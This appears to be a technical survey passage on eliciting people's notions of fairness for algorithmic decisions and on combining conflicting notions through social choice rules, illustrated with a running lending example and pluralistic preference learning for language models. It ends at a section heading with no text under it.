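The basic step in finding the weights is a binary search. Suppose the only unknown is how a person trades one kind of error against the other. Each possible trade-off has a best classifier, so the algorithm can order these classifiers from the strictest to the most lenient. Along this order, the person's preference rises to a peak and then falls. The algorithm takes the classifiers at five evenly spaced points in the range and asks the person to compare each one with the next. These four comparisons narrow the peak's location to half the range, and the algorithm repeats the step on that half.

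Group gaps make this harder because an absolute value changes direction at zero. Hiranandani and colleagues get round the problem by choosing what they show:

1. To find a₁ and a₂, they compare classifiers with identical error rates in both groups, so that the gaps vanish.
2. To find b₁ and b₂, they fix one group at a trivial rule, such as approving everyone, and vary the other. The sign of every gap is then known in advance and the cost is linear.
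3. To find λ, they fix one group at a coin toss and search along a single line of classifiers for the other.

They also need every classifier in a question to be possible to build. They prove that if each group's data carry some information about the outcome, there is a region of error rates around those of a coin toss that is achievable for every group.

With k possible outcomes and m groups, there are q = k² − k kinds of error. The number of comparisons needed for a precision of ε grows in proportion to q log(1/ε) for the error weights, m(m − 1)/2 times that for the gap weights, and log(1/ε) for λ. The total is therefore roughly proportional to the number of unknown weights, but it is still a large number of comparisons for a person to make. At the precision used in the experiments, the published formulas give about 550 comparisons for two outcomes and two groups, and about 68,000 for five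 outcomes and five groups.

Simulated stakeholders answered these questions in the experiments. Hiranandani and colleagues generated 100 random cost functions for each combination of two to five outcomes and groups, and the algorithm recovered them closely. On four real datasets, it ranked 100 classifiers almost exactly as the simulated stakeholder would, and better than standard measures such as accuracy did. Every simulated stakeholder had a cost function of the assumed form, so these tests check the algorithm but not whether people think this way. The proof allows for wrong answers only when the two classifiers are nearly equal in cost.

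*Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (Hiranandani, Mathur and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to squared gaps, which suit someone who thinks one gap of 10 points is worse than two gaps of 5. The algorithm runs the linear search in several small regions and combines the slopes it finds. The paper proves that no method could succeed with substantially fewer questions.

Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues tested the basic search on ten people in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (2022). The search estimated only how each person weighed missed cancers against false alarms in cancer diagnosis, so the study did not involve group fairness. Participants saw two diagnostic systems side by side, drawn as flow charts and bar charts, and chose the one they preferred. With the precision set at 0.05, the search takes five rounds of four comparisons.

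All ten said that missing a cancer was worse than a false alarm, but none could say with full confidence how much worse. The weights inferred from their choices imply that one missed cancer was as bad as anything from about 2 to 31 false alarms. The researchers then asked each person 15 more questions with random pairs of systems. The inferred weights predicted between 73 and 100 per cent of each person's answers, and at least 87 per cent for nine of the ten people. Ali and colleagues did not compare these predictions with those of a simpler method. Since everyone agreed on which error was worse, always predicting a preference for the system that missed fewer cancers might have done nearly as well.

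A full search that includes gaps between groups would require each person to make hundreds of comparisons. Some experimenters have instead used adaptive questions to find just which of a few named definitions best fits a person's choices.

### Learning who counts as similar

Individual fairness requires a number for the distance between two applicants, which few people could give. They could more easily say whether an applicant is more like Alice or more like Bob. In 2020, Ilvento proposed learning the distance mostly from such comparisons, with a few numerical questions to set the scale. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026) say in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* that this method requires people to answer every comparison perfectly. Their algorithm uses only comparisons and tolerates mistakes.

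They assume that a person is more likely to make a mistake when the two distances are close. If an expert judges whether person i is more like j or more like k, then

P(expert chooses k) = 1 / (1 + exp(d²(i, k) − d²(i, j)))

When j and k are equally far from i, the expert is equally likely to pick either. When their squared distances from i are 1 and 3, the expert picks the nearer person 88 per cent of the time.

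They also assume a particular form for the distance, known as a Mahalanobis distance:

d²(x, x′) = (x − x′)ᵀK(x − x′)

The matrix K determines how much each difference between two people matters. If the features are income and length of credit history, a credit officer's K might give weight to both, while a newcomer's might give no weight to credit history. Off-diagonal entries let differences in two features reinforce or offset each other.

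The algorithm makes a rough estimate of K and then improves it step by step. For the rough estimate, it treats each pair of people as a competitor in a tournament. A pair wins when an expert judges the two people in it to be further apart than the two in another pair, and the algorithm works out distances from the results. The improvement steps need this starting point because they could get stuck far from the right answer if they began from an arbitrary one. Olson and colleagues prove that after T steps with n people, the error in K is at most a constant times e^(−T) + 1/n. In tests where the true distance was known, a decision rule that was fair by the estimated distance was also close to fair by the true one.

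The 1/n in this bound requires many answers, because the theorem assumes that experts answer a fixed fraction of all possible questions. With 100 people there are 970,200 possible questions, counting each order of j and k separately, so one per cent is nearly 10,000. The theorem also assumes a single true distance. If a credit officer and a newcomer share the work, the algorithm will produce one K from their combined answers, which may not describe either person's notion of fairness.

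### Auditors who flag unfair decisions

A lender can also start lending and let an auditor object to unfair decisions. In 2018 Gillen and colleagues proposed an auditor who recognizes unfairness on seeing it but cannot write down a measure of how similar two people are. They assumed that the auditor's sense of similarity follows a Mahalanobis distance and that the auditor reports every violation. *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (2020) dropped both assumptions, according to Bechavod's *Monotone Individual Fairness* (2024). It lets the auditor's sense of similarity take almost any form and needs only one reported pair per round.

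Each round has the same steps. The lender adopts a decision rule, a batch of applicants arrives, and the auditor looks at their chances of approval. A violation occurs when

h(x) − h(x′) > d(x, x′) + α

where d is the gap the auditor considers justified and α is a margin that keeps small differences from counting. The lender learns which pair the auditor objected to, but not by how much the gap was too large, and adjusts the rule for the next round.

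A lender with several auditors needs a way to combine their objections. *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (2022) uses a panel that reports a violation when enough auditors object, with an adjustable threshold. The auditors' task is the same at every threshold, so the lender can use the same feedback to compare thresholds and see how fairness trades off against accuracy. Bechavod allows any rule in which an additional objection never cancels a violation. For example, a panel of five could report a pair if four members object or if one particular member does.

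Bechavod proves that, for any pair of applicants, every such panel behaves exactly like one auditor. Suppose the margin α is zero and three auditors think that Alice's chance may exceed Bob's by at most 5, 15 and 30 points. As the gap widens, the auditors object in order of strictness, so the panel's verdict changes at one auditor's limit. That limit is 15 points if an objection requires a majority, 30 if it must be unanimous, and 5 if any member can object alone. A different auditor may be decisive for another pair, since people who are strict about income may be lenient about credit history.

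This makes panels as easy to analyse as single auditors, but harder to run. If each member names only one objectionable pair, they may all name different pairs and miss one that most of them object to. Members without a veto therefore have to judge every pair in the batch, or 190 pairs for 20 applicants.

The theorem bounds two totals over T rounds. Regret, measured against the most accurate fixed rule that would never have caused a violation under a slightly stricter margin, grows no faster than √T. The number of rounds with a violation grows no faster than T^(3/4). Both totals become negligible as a share of T, even if applicants, auditors and panel rules change from round to round in whatever way is worst for the algorithm. A lender can also accept more regret in return for fewer violations.

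The improvement can be slow. Leaving constants aside, T^(3/4) is 10 per cent of 10,000 rounds and 3 per cent of a million. If each round is one day's applications, 10,000 rounds take 27 years. Banks also don't learn whether the applicants they reject would have repaid. For that case, Bechavod's bounds rise to T^(2/3) for regret and T^(5/6) for violations, which would allow violations in 22 per cent of 10,000 rounds. These are worst-case limits, and an actual lender might do much better.

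The guarantee also compares only people in the same batch. If Alice applies in Monday's batch and Bob in Tuesday's, the lender can treat them differently without violating the guarantee. Auditors object after the lender has adopted a rule, so the improvement benefits later applicants but not the person in the reported pair who has already been given an unfair chance of a loan.

*Learning Fair Allocation of Indivisible Items from Limited Feedback* (2026) applies the same kind of feedback to allocating indivisible goods. The fairness criterion is fixed from the start. The algorithm proposes a complete allocation and, if it is unfair, learns of one violation before trying again. It learns only from these reported violations.

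### Inferring priorities from past choices

Officials who divide benefits between groups often leave a record of their choices. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) examines whether an algorithm can infer from such a record how an official balances the total benefit against its distribution. One example in the paper is closing schools during the Covid-19 pandemic, which helped medically vulnerable people but harmed students and parents.

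They assume that the official is maximising a weighted power mean. If party i has utility uᵢ and weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1, this is

M(u; w, p) = (Σ wᵢuᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

With equal weights, p = 1 ranks options by total utility. As p approaches 0 the formula becomes Nash welfare, and as p approaches minus infinity it becomes maximin. A lower p means more concern for the worse off. Pardeshi and colleagues justify using power means by citing earlier proofs that only power means satisfy a set of standard axioms, including the requirement that a change of scale not affect the ranking.

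The earlier example of three loan programmes shows how to infer p from a person's choices. The concentrated programme gave the two neighbourhoods 10 and 1 units, the level programme 4 and 4, and the mixed programme 7 and 3. With equal weights, the concentrated programme is best when p is above about 0.73, and the level programme when p is below about −1.63. An official who picks the mixed programme has a p between those values, and further choices narrow the range.

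For n parties, the number of pairwise comparisons the algorithm needs grows with log n if the weights are known and with n log n if it must also learn them. If a share ρ of the recorded choices are random mistakes, the number rises by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ρ)², which is 4 when a quarter of them are wrong. Even for two parties with known weights, the theorem requires about 1.6 million comparisons to ensure, with 95 per cent confidence, that the learned function's error rate in predicting choices is within 10 percentage points of the best possible.

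The researchers tested their algorithm on utilities from a food donation service, where an earlier project had modelled the preferences of 18 stakeholders. They simulated the decision-maker by choosing p and the weights and adding noise to the resulting choices. The algorithm's predictions and its estimates of the weights improved with more data and less noise. Its estimates of p varied more when it learned from comparisons and the true p was negative, possibly because changing p in that range has little effect on which option the decision-maker prefers. An algorithm can therefore predict an official's choices quite well without establishing how egalitarian that official is.

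To learn from real records, the method needs estimates of how much each party gained from each option, and Pardeshi and colleagues acknowledge that these contain errors. The method also attributes every choice to the official's view of welfare. If a health department kept schools open because it could not pay for remote teaching, the algorithm would treat the budget limit as a judgement about whose interests matter.

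### What the methods ask and assume

| Method | What people do | Main assumption | What the theorem bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of people (Jung and colleagues) | Say who should do at least as well as whom | Learning software finds the best rule | Error rate and average violation of demands |
| Decision rules (Hiranandani and colleagues) | Choose between sets of error rates | Cost is a weighted sum of errors and gaps | Error in the weights |
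| Similarity (Olson and colleagues) | Say which of two people is more like a third | One distance of a set form lies behind all the answers | Error in the distance |
| Auditing (Bechavod) | Object to unfair decisions | Auditors notice violations larger than α | Regret and rounds with a violation |
| Past choices (Pardeshi and colleagues) | Choose between outcomes | Utilities are known and welfare is a power mean | Error in predicting choices |

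The methods suit different stakeholders. The newcomer who objects to the use of credit history can express that objection through pairwise judgments, similarity questions or audits. The applicants, who are concerned with errors, can compare classifiers. The regulator's demand for equal approval rates is already a formula, so it needs no elicitation. Jung and colleagues' algorithm can add standard group criteria to the pairwise demands.

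An algorithm that assumes more about a person's notion of fairness can infer more about cases nobody has asked about. Once Hiranandani and colleagues have a person's weights, they can score any classifier. But if the person's notion has some other form, the search still returns weights, and only further questions like those of Ali and colleagues would reveal the poor fit. Jung and colleagues avoid that risk by assuming nothing about the notion's form. As a result, they can guarantee only that violations will be small on average, and they don't learn why someone objects to a particular pair.

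All these methods also assume that a person has a fixed view of what is fair. The proofs allow for various kinds of noise in the person's answers, but they don't cover someone who is still working out what is fair and answers differently next week.

These algorithms also need a way to combine the judgments of people who disagree. Jung and colleagues weight demands by the number of people who make them, and Bechavod leaves the choice of panel rule to the lender. Hiranandani and colleagues suggest that a group of experts, or even a whole user population, could answer in place of one person. But if three stakeholders vote on each comparison, a majority can prefer rule A to rule B, B to C, and C to A, and no cost function fits those answers.

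## Rules for combining conflicting notions into one decision

Majority votes between pairs of decision rules can form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so a lender with several stakeholders needs another way to choose one. Voting theory, welfare economics and bargaining theory all offer methods, and one simple model covers them. The lender has a set of feasible decision rules that its budget, its data and the law allow. An aggregation rule uses the stakeholders' fairness notions to pick one of these, or a lottery over several.

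The form of the notions limits what an aggregation rule can do with them.

| Form | Example | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set of constraints | Jung and colleagues' demands about pairs of people | Which rules a person accepts | Which of two acceptable rules is better |
| Ranking | A list of policies from best to worst | Which of two rules a person prefers | By how much |
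| Utility or cost function | Hiranandani and colleagues' weighted errors and gaps | How much better one rule is for that person | Whether one person's unit equals another's |

With utilities, the lender can choose a social welfare function W and solve

maximise W(u₁(h), …, uₙ(h)) over all feasible rules h

*Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (Chen and Hooker, 2022) proposes a general approach to fairness in AI: choose the decision that maximises a social welfare function W, which combines people's utilities into one number. In the paper's mortgage example, a lender divides a limited budget among applicants, and each applicant's utility is the size of the loan multiplied by the predicted chance of repaying it. If W is the sum of the utilities, the money goes first to the applicants most likely to repay. A W that favours people who are worse off would also fund some riskier applicants.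 Chen and Hooker argue that a lender using this approach need not decide which groups to protect. However, their formula counts a loan as worth little to anyone with a low predicted chance of repaying, so a biased prediction also distorts the estimate of who benefits.

Utilities can instead measure how well a rule matches each stakeholder's fairness notion. The formulas stay the same, but the people they protect change. Maximin over applicants helps the worst-off applicant, while maximin over notions helps the least satisfied stakeholder, possibly an official who thinks too many immigrants get loans. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) therefore leaves it to someone to decide beforehand who the parties are, how much weight each gets and which preferences are admissible.

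### Three policies and five rules

Suppose a lender is deciding how much weight to give the length of an applicant's credit history. Policy A gives it full weight, policy B ignores it and policy C gives it a little. A credit officer, a branch manager and a newcomer to the country score each policy from 0 to 1. The figures are made up.

| | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit officer | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | |
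| Branch manager | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | |
| Newcomer | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.35 | |
| Sum | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.85 | A |
| Borda points | 4 | 2 | 3 | A |
| Lowest score (maximin) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.35 | B |
| Product (Nash welfare) | 0.09 | 0.125 | 0.196 | C |
| Largest regret | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | C |

The Borda count uses only rankings. With three options, each person gives 2 points to the best, 1 to the next and 0 to the worst. Minimax regret uses the gap between each person's score under a policy and the best score that person could have had. This gap is the person's regret, and the rule picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Under A, for example, the newcomer gets 0.1 instead of 0.5, a regret of 0.4.

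All three policies are Pareto-efficient. Constraints can also lead to C. If the officer and the manager accept any policy they score at 0.6 or more, and the newcomer accepts any from 0.3, then C is the only policy acceptable to all. If the newcomer requires at least 0.4, no policy is acceptable to all. The lender then has to relax somebody's constraint or choose by number of acceptances, which leaves A and C tied with two each.

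### Comparing one person's scores with another's

Suppose the newcomer had used a scale three times as long, and scored A, B and C at 0.3, 1.5 and 1.05. Her preferences are the same, but C now has the highest total, with 2.55 against 2.5 for B and 2.2 for A. If her scale were more than about 3.3 times as long, B would have the highest total. Whoever sets her scale can therefore make any of the three policies win.

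Tripling her scores also changes the maximin choice from B to C. The minimax regret choice remains C, but it changes to B if her scores are quadrupled. The Nash welfare choice remains C whatever the factor, because every product grows by the same proportion, and the Borda choice remains A because her ranking has not changed.

Using the sum therefore assumes that a gain of 0.1 means as much for one stakeholder as for another, and using maximin assumes that a score of 0.5 describes the same level of satisfaction for everyone. Nash welfare requires neither assumption, but it does require a meaningful zero. If the newcomer adds 0.4 to each of her scores, Nash welfare picks A instead of C, while the sum ranks the policies as before. Zhong and colleagues review the general result that, within the standard family of power means, only Nash welfare keeps the same ranking when one person's utility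 is multiplied by a positive constant, and only the sum does when a constant is added to it.

A lender that cannot compare the raw scores can normalise them, for example by setting each person's worst option to 0 and best to 1. C then scores 0.6 for the officer, 0.5 for the manager and 0.625 for the newcomer. A still has the highest sum, but C is the best option under maximin, Nash welfare and minimax regret.

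Philosophers face the same problem when they ask how to act without knowing which moral theory is true, since a theory of rights and a theory of total happiness have no common unit. One of their proposals, variance normalisation, rescales each theory's scores to have the same variance across the options. Applied to the three stakeholders, it makes the sum favour A whatever scale the newcomer used. It stops anyone from dominating by using large numbers, but it gives a person who hardly cares about the decision as much influence as one whose livelihood depends on it.

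Both kinds of normalisation depend on which options are on the list. Suppose the lender adds policy D, with scores of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and policy E, with scores of 0, 0 and 0.3. Everyone likes both of them less than C, but under either method, adding them changes the policy with the highest normalised sum from A to C. The new policies stretch the officer's and manager's scales, which shrinks the gap between A and C on them.

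Another proposal treats the moral theories as parties to a negotiation. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of each party's gain over what it would get if talks failed. If everyone's fallback is zero, the solution is C. But suppose the lender keeps its present policy if talks fail, and the officer scores that policy at 0.7, the manager at 0.6 and the newcomer at 0. The officer and manager would then refuse B. The product is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.009 for A and 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.0035 for C, so A is chosen. Bargaining removes the need for a common unit, but it favours those who already do well under the existing arrangement.

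### Arrow's theorem

The lender could avoid comparing scores by asking only for rankings. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this has a price. With three or more options, and any rankings allowed, no method of producing a consistent collective ranking meets all three of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
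- No single person's preferences always prevail.

The Borda count fails the second condition. With D and E added, the officer and manager rank the policies A, C, B, D, E, and the newcomer ranks them B, C, E, D, A. The points are now 8 for A, 8 for B and 9 for C, so C wins, even though nobody has changed their mind about A and C. Under Borda, the people who draw up the list of options can influence the result by adding policies that have no chance of winning.

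Arrow's theorem applies to methods that use only rankings. Adding up comparable utilities meets all three conditions, so the theorem does not rule out fair aggregation. But a lender that refuses to compare how much people care cannot meet all three conditions at once.

It may also reduce total welfare. If the newcomer's stakes are ten times as large as her scores suggest, A produces a total of 2.9 and B 6.0, but Borda still chooses A. A voting rule's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best possible total to the total the rule achieves. *Utilitarian Distortion with Predictions* (2025) gives the best possible bound from rankings alone, which grows with the square of the number of options. Even that bound assumes that everyone's utilities are on a comparable scale.

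*Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) gives a more favorable result for Borda. It assumes that people choose somewhat at random, but more consistently when they see a larger difference between two options. Under this assumption, how often people choose one option over another partly reflects how strongly they prefer it, and Borda-style methods have robust welfare guarantees.

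### Misreporting a fairness notion

So far everyone has answered honestly. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that under any rule that turns rankings into a single winner, someone can sometimes gain by misreporting, provided at least three options can win and no one is a dictator. Under Borda, for example, the newcomer can pretend that C is her favourite. C then ties with A at 4 points, which gives her a chance of a policy she prefers to A.

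Stakeholders can use the same tactic when they report utilities. If the lender adds up scores between 0 and 1, the newcomer can give B a 1 and the others 0, and B wins by 2.0 to 1.9. The officer can make A win again by giving B a 0. Under Nash welfare, a single score of zero rules an option out, so the newcomer can get B by claiming that A and C are worthless to her.

Someone answering questions about fairness could misreport their views by objecting to pairs of applicants whose treatment they find acceptable, or by claiming to tolerate no gap between groups when they would accept one of ten points. An interviewer cannot check these answers against a record, as they could check a claim about income against a payslip. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) found very few rules that resist misreporting when people may hold any ranking.

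Taking the median of stakeholders' answers removes the incentive to lie when they are choosing a single number and each prefers results closer to their own ideal. Suppose three officials are choosing the largest permitted gap in approval rates, and want 2, 4 and 12 points. If the lender uses the average, the limit is 6, but the official who wants 12 can get it by asking for 30. If the lender uses the median, the limit is 4, and this official cannot raise it by exaggerating. The method does not extend easily to choices with several dimensions.

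### Voting with predicted preferences

Stakeholders cannot vote on every case in a busy system. In virtual democracy, a computer learns a model of each person's preferences from earlier answers, predicts how that person would vote on a new case, and counts the predicted votes. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) presents a version for dilemmas involving self-driving cars. It uses 18 million comparisons by 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine, a website that asked people whom a car should save in an unavoidable crash.

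Noothigattu and colleagues merged the voters' models into one because consulting so many in a split second was impractical. In the merged model, each option has an average score, and people's rankings vary randomly around the order of these averages. They prove that the option with the highest average wins, or at least ties, under almost any familiar voting rule. If X has a higher average than Y, every ranking that puts X above Y is at least as common as the same ranking with X and Y swapped. A rule that treats voters alike and options alike, and never penalises an option for rising in someone's ranking, therefore cannot elect Y without also electing X.

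The theorem makes the choice of voting rule irrelevant, but only because the merging has already removed the conflict. In the lending example, the average scores are 0.67 for A, 0.62 for C and 0.5 for B, so every voting rule the theorem covers would accept A. In the merged model, the newcomer's ranking of B, C, A is the least common of the six possible rankings, even though one in three stakeholders holds it.

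In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) keep a separate model of each voter. They designed their method for a food donation service with few voters and enough time to consult every model, so the choice of voting rule matters. The models got about 10 per cent of comparisons wrong, so the researchers looked for a rule that would usually give the same result on the predicted votes as on the true ones.

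They assume that the chance of predicting a ranking σ for someone whose true ranking is σ* is proportional to

φ^d(σ, σ*)

where d counts the pairs of options that the two rankings put in a different order, and φ lies between 0 and 1. A smaller φ means better predictions. They prove that if two options are far enough apart in average Borda points, the chance that prediction errors reverse them falls exponentially with the number of voters.

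Rules that follow the majority on every pair, whenever those majorities form a consistent order, have no such guarantee. Suppose 1,000 voters rank ten options, with 520 putting X first and Y second, and 480 putting Y first and X last. X beats Y by 520 to 480. If the computer orders neighbouring options correctly 90 per cent of the time, it will reverse X and Y for about 52 of the 520 voters, but for almost none of the 480, who rank the two far apart. It will therefore predict that Y wins by about 532 to 468. Adding more voters in the same proportions makes this wrong result more certain.

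Borda puts Y ahead on both the true and the predicted votes, with an average of about 8.5 points against 4.7. It is robust here because it goes against the narrow majority even on the true votes. Someone who believes majorities should prevail will think Borda's result is wrong even when every prediction is accurate, and Kahng and colleagues' theorem does not address that objection.

In simulations with 100 voters and 40 options, where the voters' true rankings clustered around a single order, Kahng and colleagues saw no reversals for φ up to 0.3. At that level, the predictions put neighbouring options in the right order about 77 per cent of the time. With worse predictions, options with similar scores changed places, but the risk fell quickly as the gap between their scores widened. Both the theorem and the simulations assume that errors for different voters are independent. If all the models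 lack a feature that matters to people, they will tend to err in the same direction, and adding voters will not cancel the error.

Majority-based rules work well when voters all have imperfect impressions of one true ranking. Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah prove in *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?* that the number of votes these rules need to recover that ranking grows only with the logarithm of the number of options, and that no rule can do fundamentally better. These rules therefore suit a panel estimating which borrowers will repay, but not stakeholders who disagree about which borrowers deserve priority, because those stakeholders have no common true ranking to recover.

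### How averaging can silence a minority

Noothigattu and colleagues model each voter as a list of weights on features, such as the age of the people at risk, and average these lists to get one merged model. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) objects to this averaging, showing that a minority can win less than its share of the disputes even if everyone is honest.

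They consider two groups whose members all agree with one another. The minority is a share α of the population. Each group's weights form an arrow of length 1, and θ is the angle between the two arrows. If cases are equally likely to point in any direction, the groups disagree on a fraction θ/180° of them. The averaged arrow lies at some angle ψ from the majority's, and the minority wins a fraction ψ/θ of the disputes. Geometry gives

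tan ψ = α sin θ / (1 − α + α cos θ)

For a minority of 30 per cent, the results are as follows.

| Angle between the groups | Cases in dispute | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 29.6% |
| 90° | 50% | 25.8% |
| 150° | 83% | 12.5% |
| 170° | 94% | 4.3% |

When the groups nearly agree, the minority gets almost its full share. That share shrinks as the groups move apart, because the opposing parts of the two arrows cancel and what remains points increasingly in the majority's direction.

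Strategic reporting makes matters worse because, whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that makes the average equal its own true preferences. A pair of reports that neither group would want to change exists only if the angle θ is below 180° − arcsin(α/(1 − α)), which is about 155° for a minority of 30 per cent. Whenever such a pair exists, the majority wins every dispute.

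The strategic result requires each group to know roughly how the other will answer, which visitors to the Moral Machine could not know. The result for honest answers does not need that assumption, so it is the more serious objection, but it does depend on the simplified model of two uniform groups. Feffer and colleagues say they chose this model to expose the problem clearly, and that variation within groups would not eliminate it.

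Taking the median of each weight removes the incentive to lie in a model with two groups, but it lets the majority win every dispute even when everyone is honest. Random dictatorship draws one person by lot and follows that person's preferences. Nobody gains by lying, and the minority prevails with probability α, its share of the participants. Critics object that this leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone who isn't drawn.

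Random dictatorship can also leave everyone worse off than necessary. In the lending example, it chooses A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3, which gives the officer, manager and newcomer average scores of 0.83, 0.77 and 0.23. A lottery with a 60 per cent chance of C and a 40 per cent chance of A raises all three averages, to 0.88, 0.78 and 0.25. A lender that makes many decisions could instead give a minority its share over the whole series. Feffer and colleagues doubt that any formula is enough, and want stakeholders to be able to debate their differences as well as vote.

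### Ranking policies by volume

A lender usually has more than three policies to choose from. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, study systems that act repeatedly in changing situations. A policy specifies what the system does in each situation, and the number of possible policies is enormous. They assume that the designers know what each stakeholder would want the system to do, perhaps from watching that person act. Watching someone act cannot reveal the scale of their utilities, so adding different people's utilities together would be arbitrary.

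One approach is to describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies fill a solid shape. A stakeholder's rank for a policy is the fraction of the shape's volume made up of policies that the stakeholder likes less. Changing the scale or zero point of anyone's utilities doesn't change these ranks.

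In the lending example, the possible policies are lotteries over A, B and C, and they fill a triangle with those three at its corners. The officer prefers C to 60 per cent of the triangle, the manager to 50 per cent and the newcomer to 62.5 per cent. Alamdari and colleagues adapt four voting methods to such ranks, which give these results:

- **Approval.** A stakeholder approves a policy that ranks above a set fraction of the others. If the fraction is a half, all three approve C. If it is 90 per cent, no lottery gets three approvals, and A gets two.
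- **Borda count.** The score is the sum of the three ranks. A wins with 1 + 1 + 0 = 2.
- **Proportional veto core.** Any share of the stakeholders can veto an equal share of the policies. The newcomer alone can block A. The officer and the manager can together block C, since both prefer 40 per cent of the triangle to it, which is more than the third they cannot veto. What survives is a range of lotteries that choose A between about 9 and 27 per cent of the time, and otherwise C.
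- **Quantile fairness.** The aim is to make the lowest of the ranks as high as possible. The best lottery chooses C about 94 per cent of the time and A about 6 per cent, and everyone prefers it to at least 55 per cent of the triangle.

Quantile fairness guarantees that there is a policy every stakeholder ranks above at least 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of all policies, however many stakeholders there are and whatever they want. The proof uses the shape's centre of gravity. By a theorem of Grünbaum, any flat cut through that point leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side, and the policies a stakeholder likes less than the central one lie on one side of such a cut. With one situation and three actions, as here, the guarantee is 4/9, or 44 per cent. The central policy does not depend on what stakeholders want, so the algorithm searches for a better one.

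Alamdari and colleagues tested the methods on a simulated inspector who can visit only one of five warehouses at a time. Stakeholders cared about different warehouses, and their penalties were randomly scaled. With five stakeholders who each cared about one warehouse, the Gini coefficient of their satisfaction was 0.44 when the inspector maximised the sum, 0.29 under maximin and about 0.02 under both Borda and quantile fairness. With ten stakeholders and overlapping interests, the coefficients were 0.20, 0.21, 0.10 and 0.06, in the same order, and Borda had a slightly higher Nash welfare than quantile fairness.

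This test favours methods that ignore scale, because the scales were meaningless and the researchers measured satisfaction after normalising it. If an incident really did hurt one stakeholder ten times as much as another, ignoring the difference would be a mistake. Volume also depends on how the designers describe the choices. Adding D and E as possible actions would change the shape and therefore everyone's ranks.

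Some of the methods are much harder to compute than others. Designers can find policies in the veto core, or close to the best quantile, in a reasonable number of steps. Finding the policy with the most approvals is NP-hard when the required fraction is above 7/8, so no known method is fast in every case. In the warehouse test, with 243 situations and ten stakeholders, every rule still ran in under ten minutes.

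Alamdari and colleagues expect that some version of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem also applies to their setting. They think manipulation would be difficult when a computer infers preferences from behaviour, because a person would have to act against their own wishes in just the right way, which a questionnaire does not require.

### Learning from several parties' feedback

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People choose between pairs of responses, developers fit a reward score that predicts those choices, and the language model learns to produce responses with high scores. Fitting one score to everyone's choices combines their preferences by a rule that nobody decided on.

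Zhong and colleagues give an example in which half the population assigns three responses rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half assigns them 0, 0.5 and 1. In the pooled data, each response wins half its comparisons against each of the others, so a single reward score cannot identify the middle response as a compromise. With a separate score for each group, Nash welfare and maximin both select the middle response. Adding the groups' scores does not single it out, because all three responses have the same total. Keeping the groups separate therefore helps only if the rule for combining them is sensitive to how rewards are distributed.

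Their method has three steps:

1. Estimate a reward function for each party. The functions differ, but all depend on the same small set of underlying dimensions, so each party's answers help to identify those dimensions for everyone.
2. Work out the range of reward functions consistent with each party's answers.
3. Choose the policy with the highest welfare when the rewards take their least favourable values within those ranges. This avoids policies that look good only because the data contain little about them.

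Welfare can be the sum, Nash welfare or maximin. In each case, the shortfall from the best policy is, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to a constant, at most

C × √((r² + d r² log d / M + log(M/δ)) / n)

Here n is the number of comparisons from each party, M the number of parties, d the number of features and r the number of shared dimensions. C grows when the data contain little information about the kinds of choices the best policy makes. Quadrupling the number of comparisons from each party halves the bound. The choice between the three objectives therefore hardly affects how much data the method needs, so the parties can choose on ethical grounds.

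Zhong and colleagues simulated 24 parties in three clusters with different preferences. Their method came closer to the best Nash welfare as the number of comparisons rose from 150 to 3,000 per party. Using a pooled reward score left Nash welfare well below that level, even when every party had equal weight in the pool, because no single score could represent all three clusters.

The guarantee depends on two choices that the data do not determine. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so Zhong and colleagues add a fixed constant to keep all rewards positive. The constant does not affect the predicted choices, but it shifts the zero point on which Nash welfare depends, and they acknowledge that a different constant may lead to a different policy. They also give every party equal weight. If the lender counted the officer and manager as one party and the newcomer as another, the newcomer's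 weight would rise from a third to a half. The theorem also assumes honest answers, and they cite later work showing that their method does not always give parties a reason to answer honestly.

For cyclic preferences, they drop reward functions and look for a von Neumann winner, a lottery that no alternative would beat on average in a pairwise vote. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by the same margin, the lottery gives each a chance of one third. The preferences of the three stakeholders in the lending example don't form a cycle. If each always votes for the policy they prefer, A beats both B and C by two votes to one, so this method always chooses A. The newcomer therefore gains nothing from having her preferences recorded separately.

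## Guarantees without choosing a single definition

Each of the lender's three policies wins under some aggregation rule, so stakeholders who disagree about fairness may also disagree about which rule to use. Researchers have therefore looked for guarantees that do not require agreement on a rule. Officials can choose from a short list that contains a good solution for every objective in dispute, stakeholders can take turns over a series of decisions, or the system can switch between criteria as complaints come in.

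### Short lists of solutions

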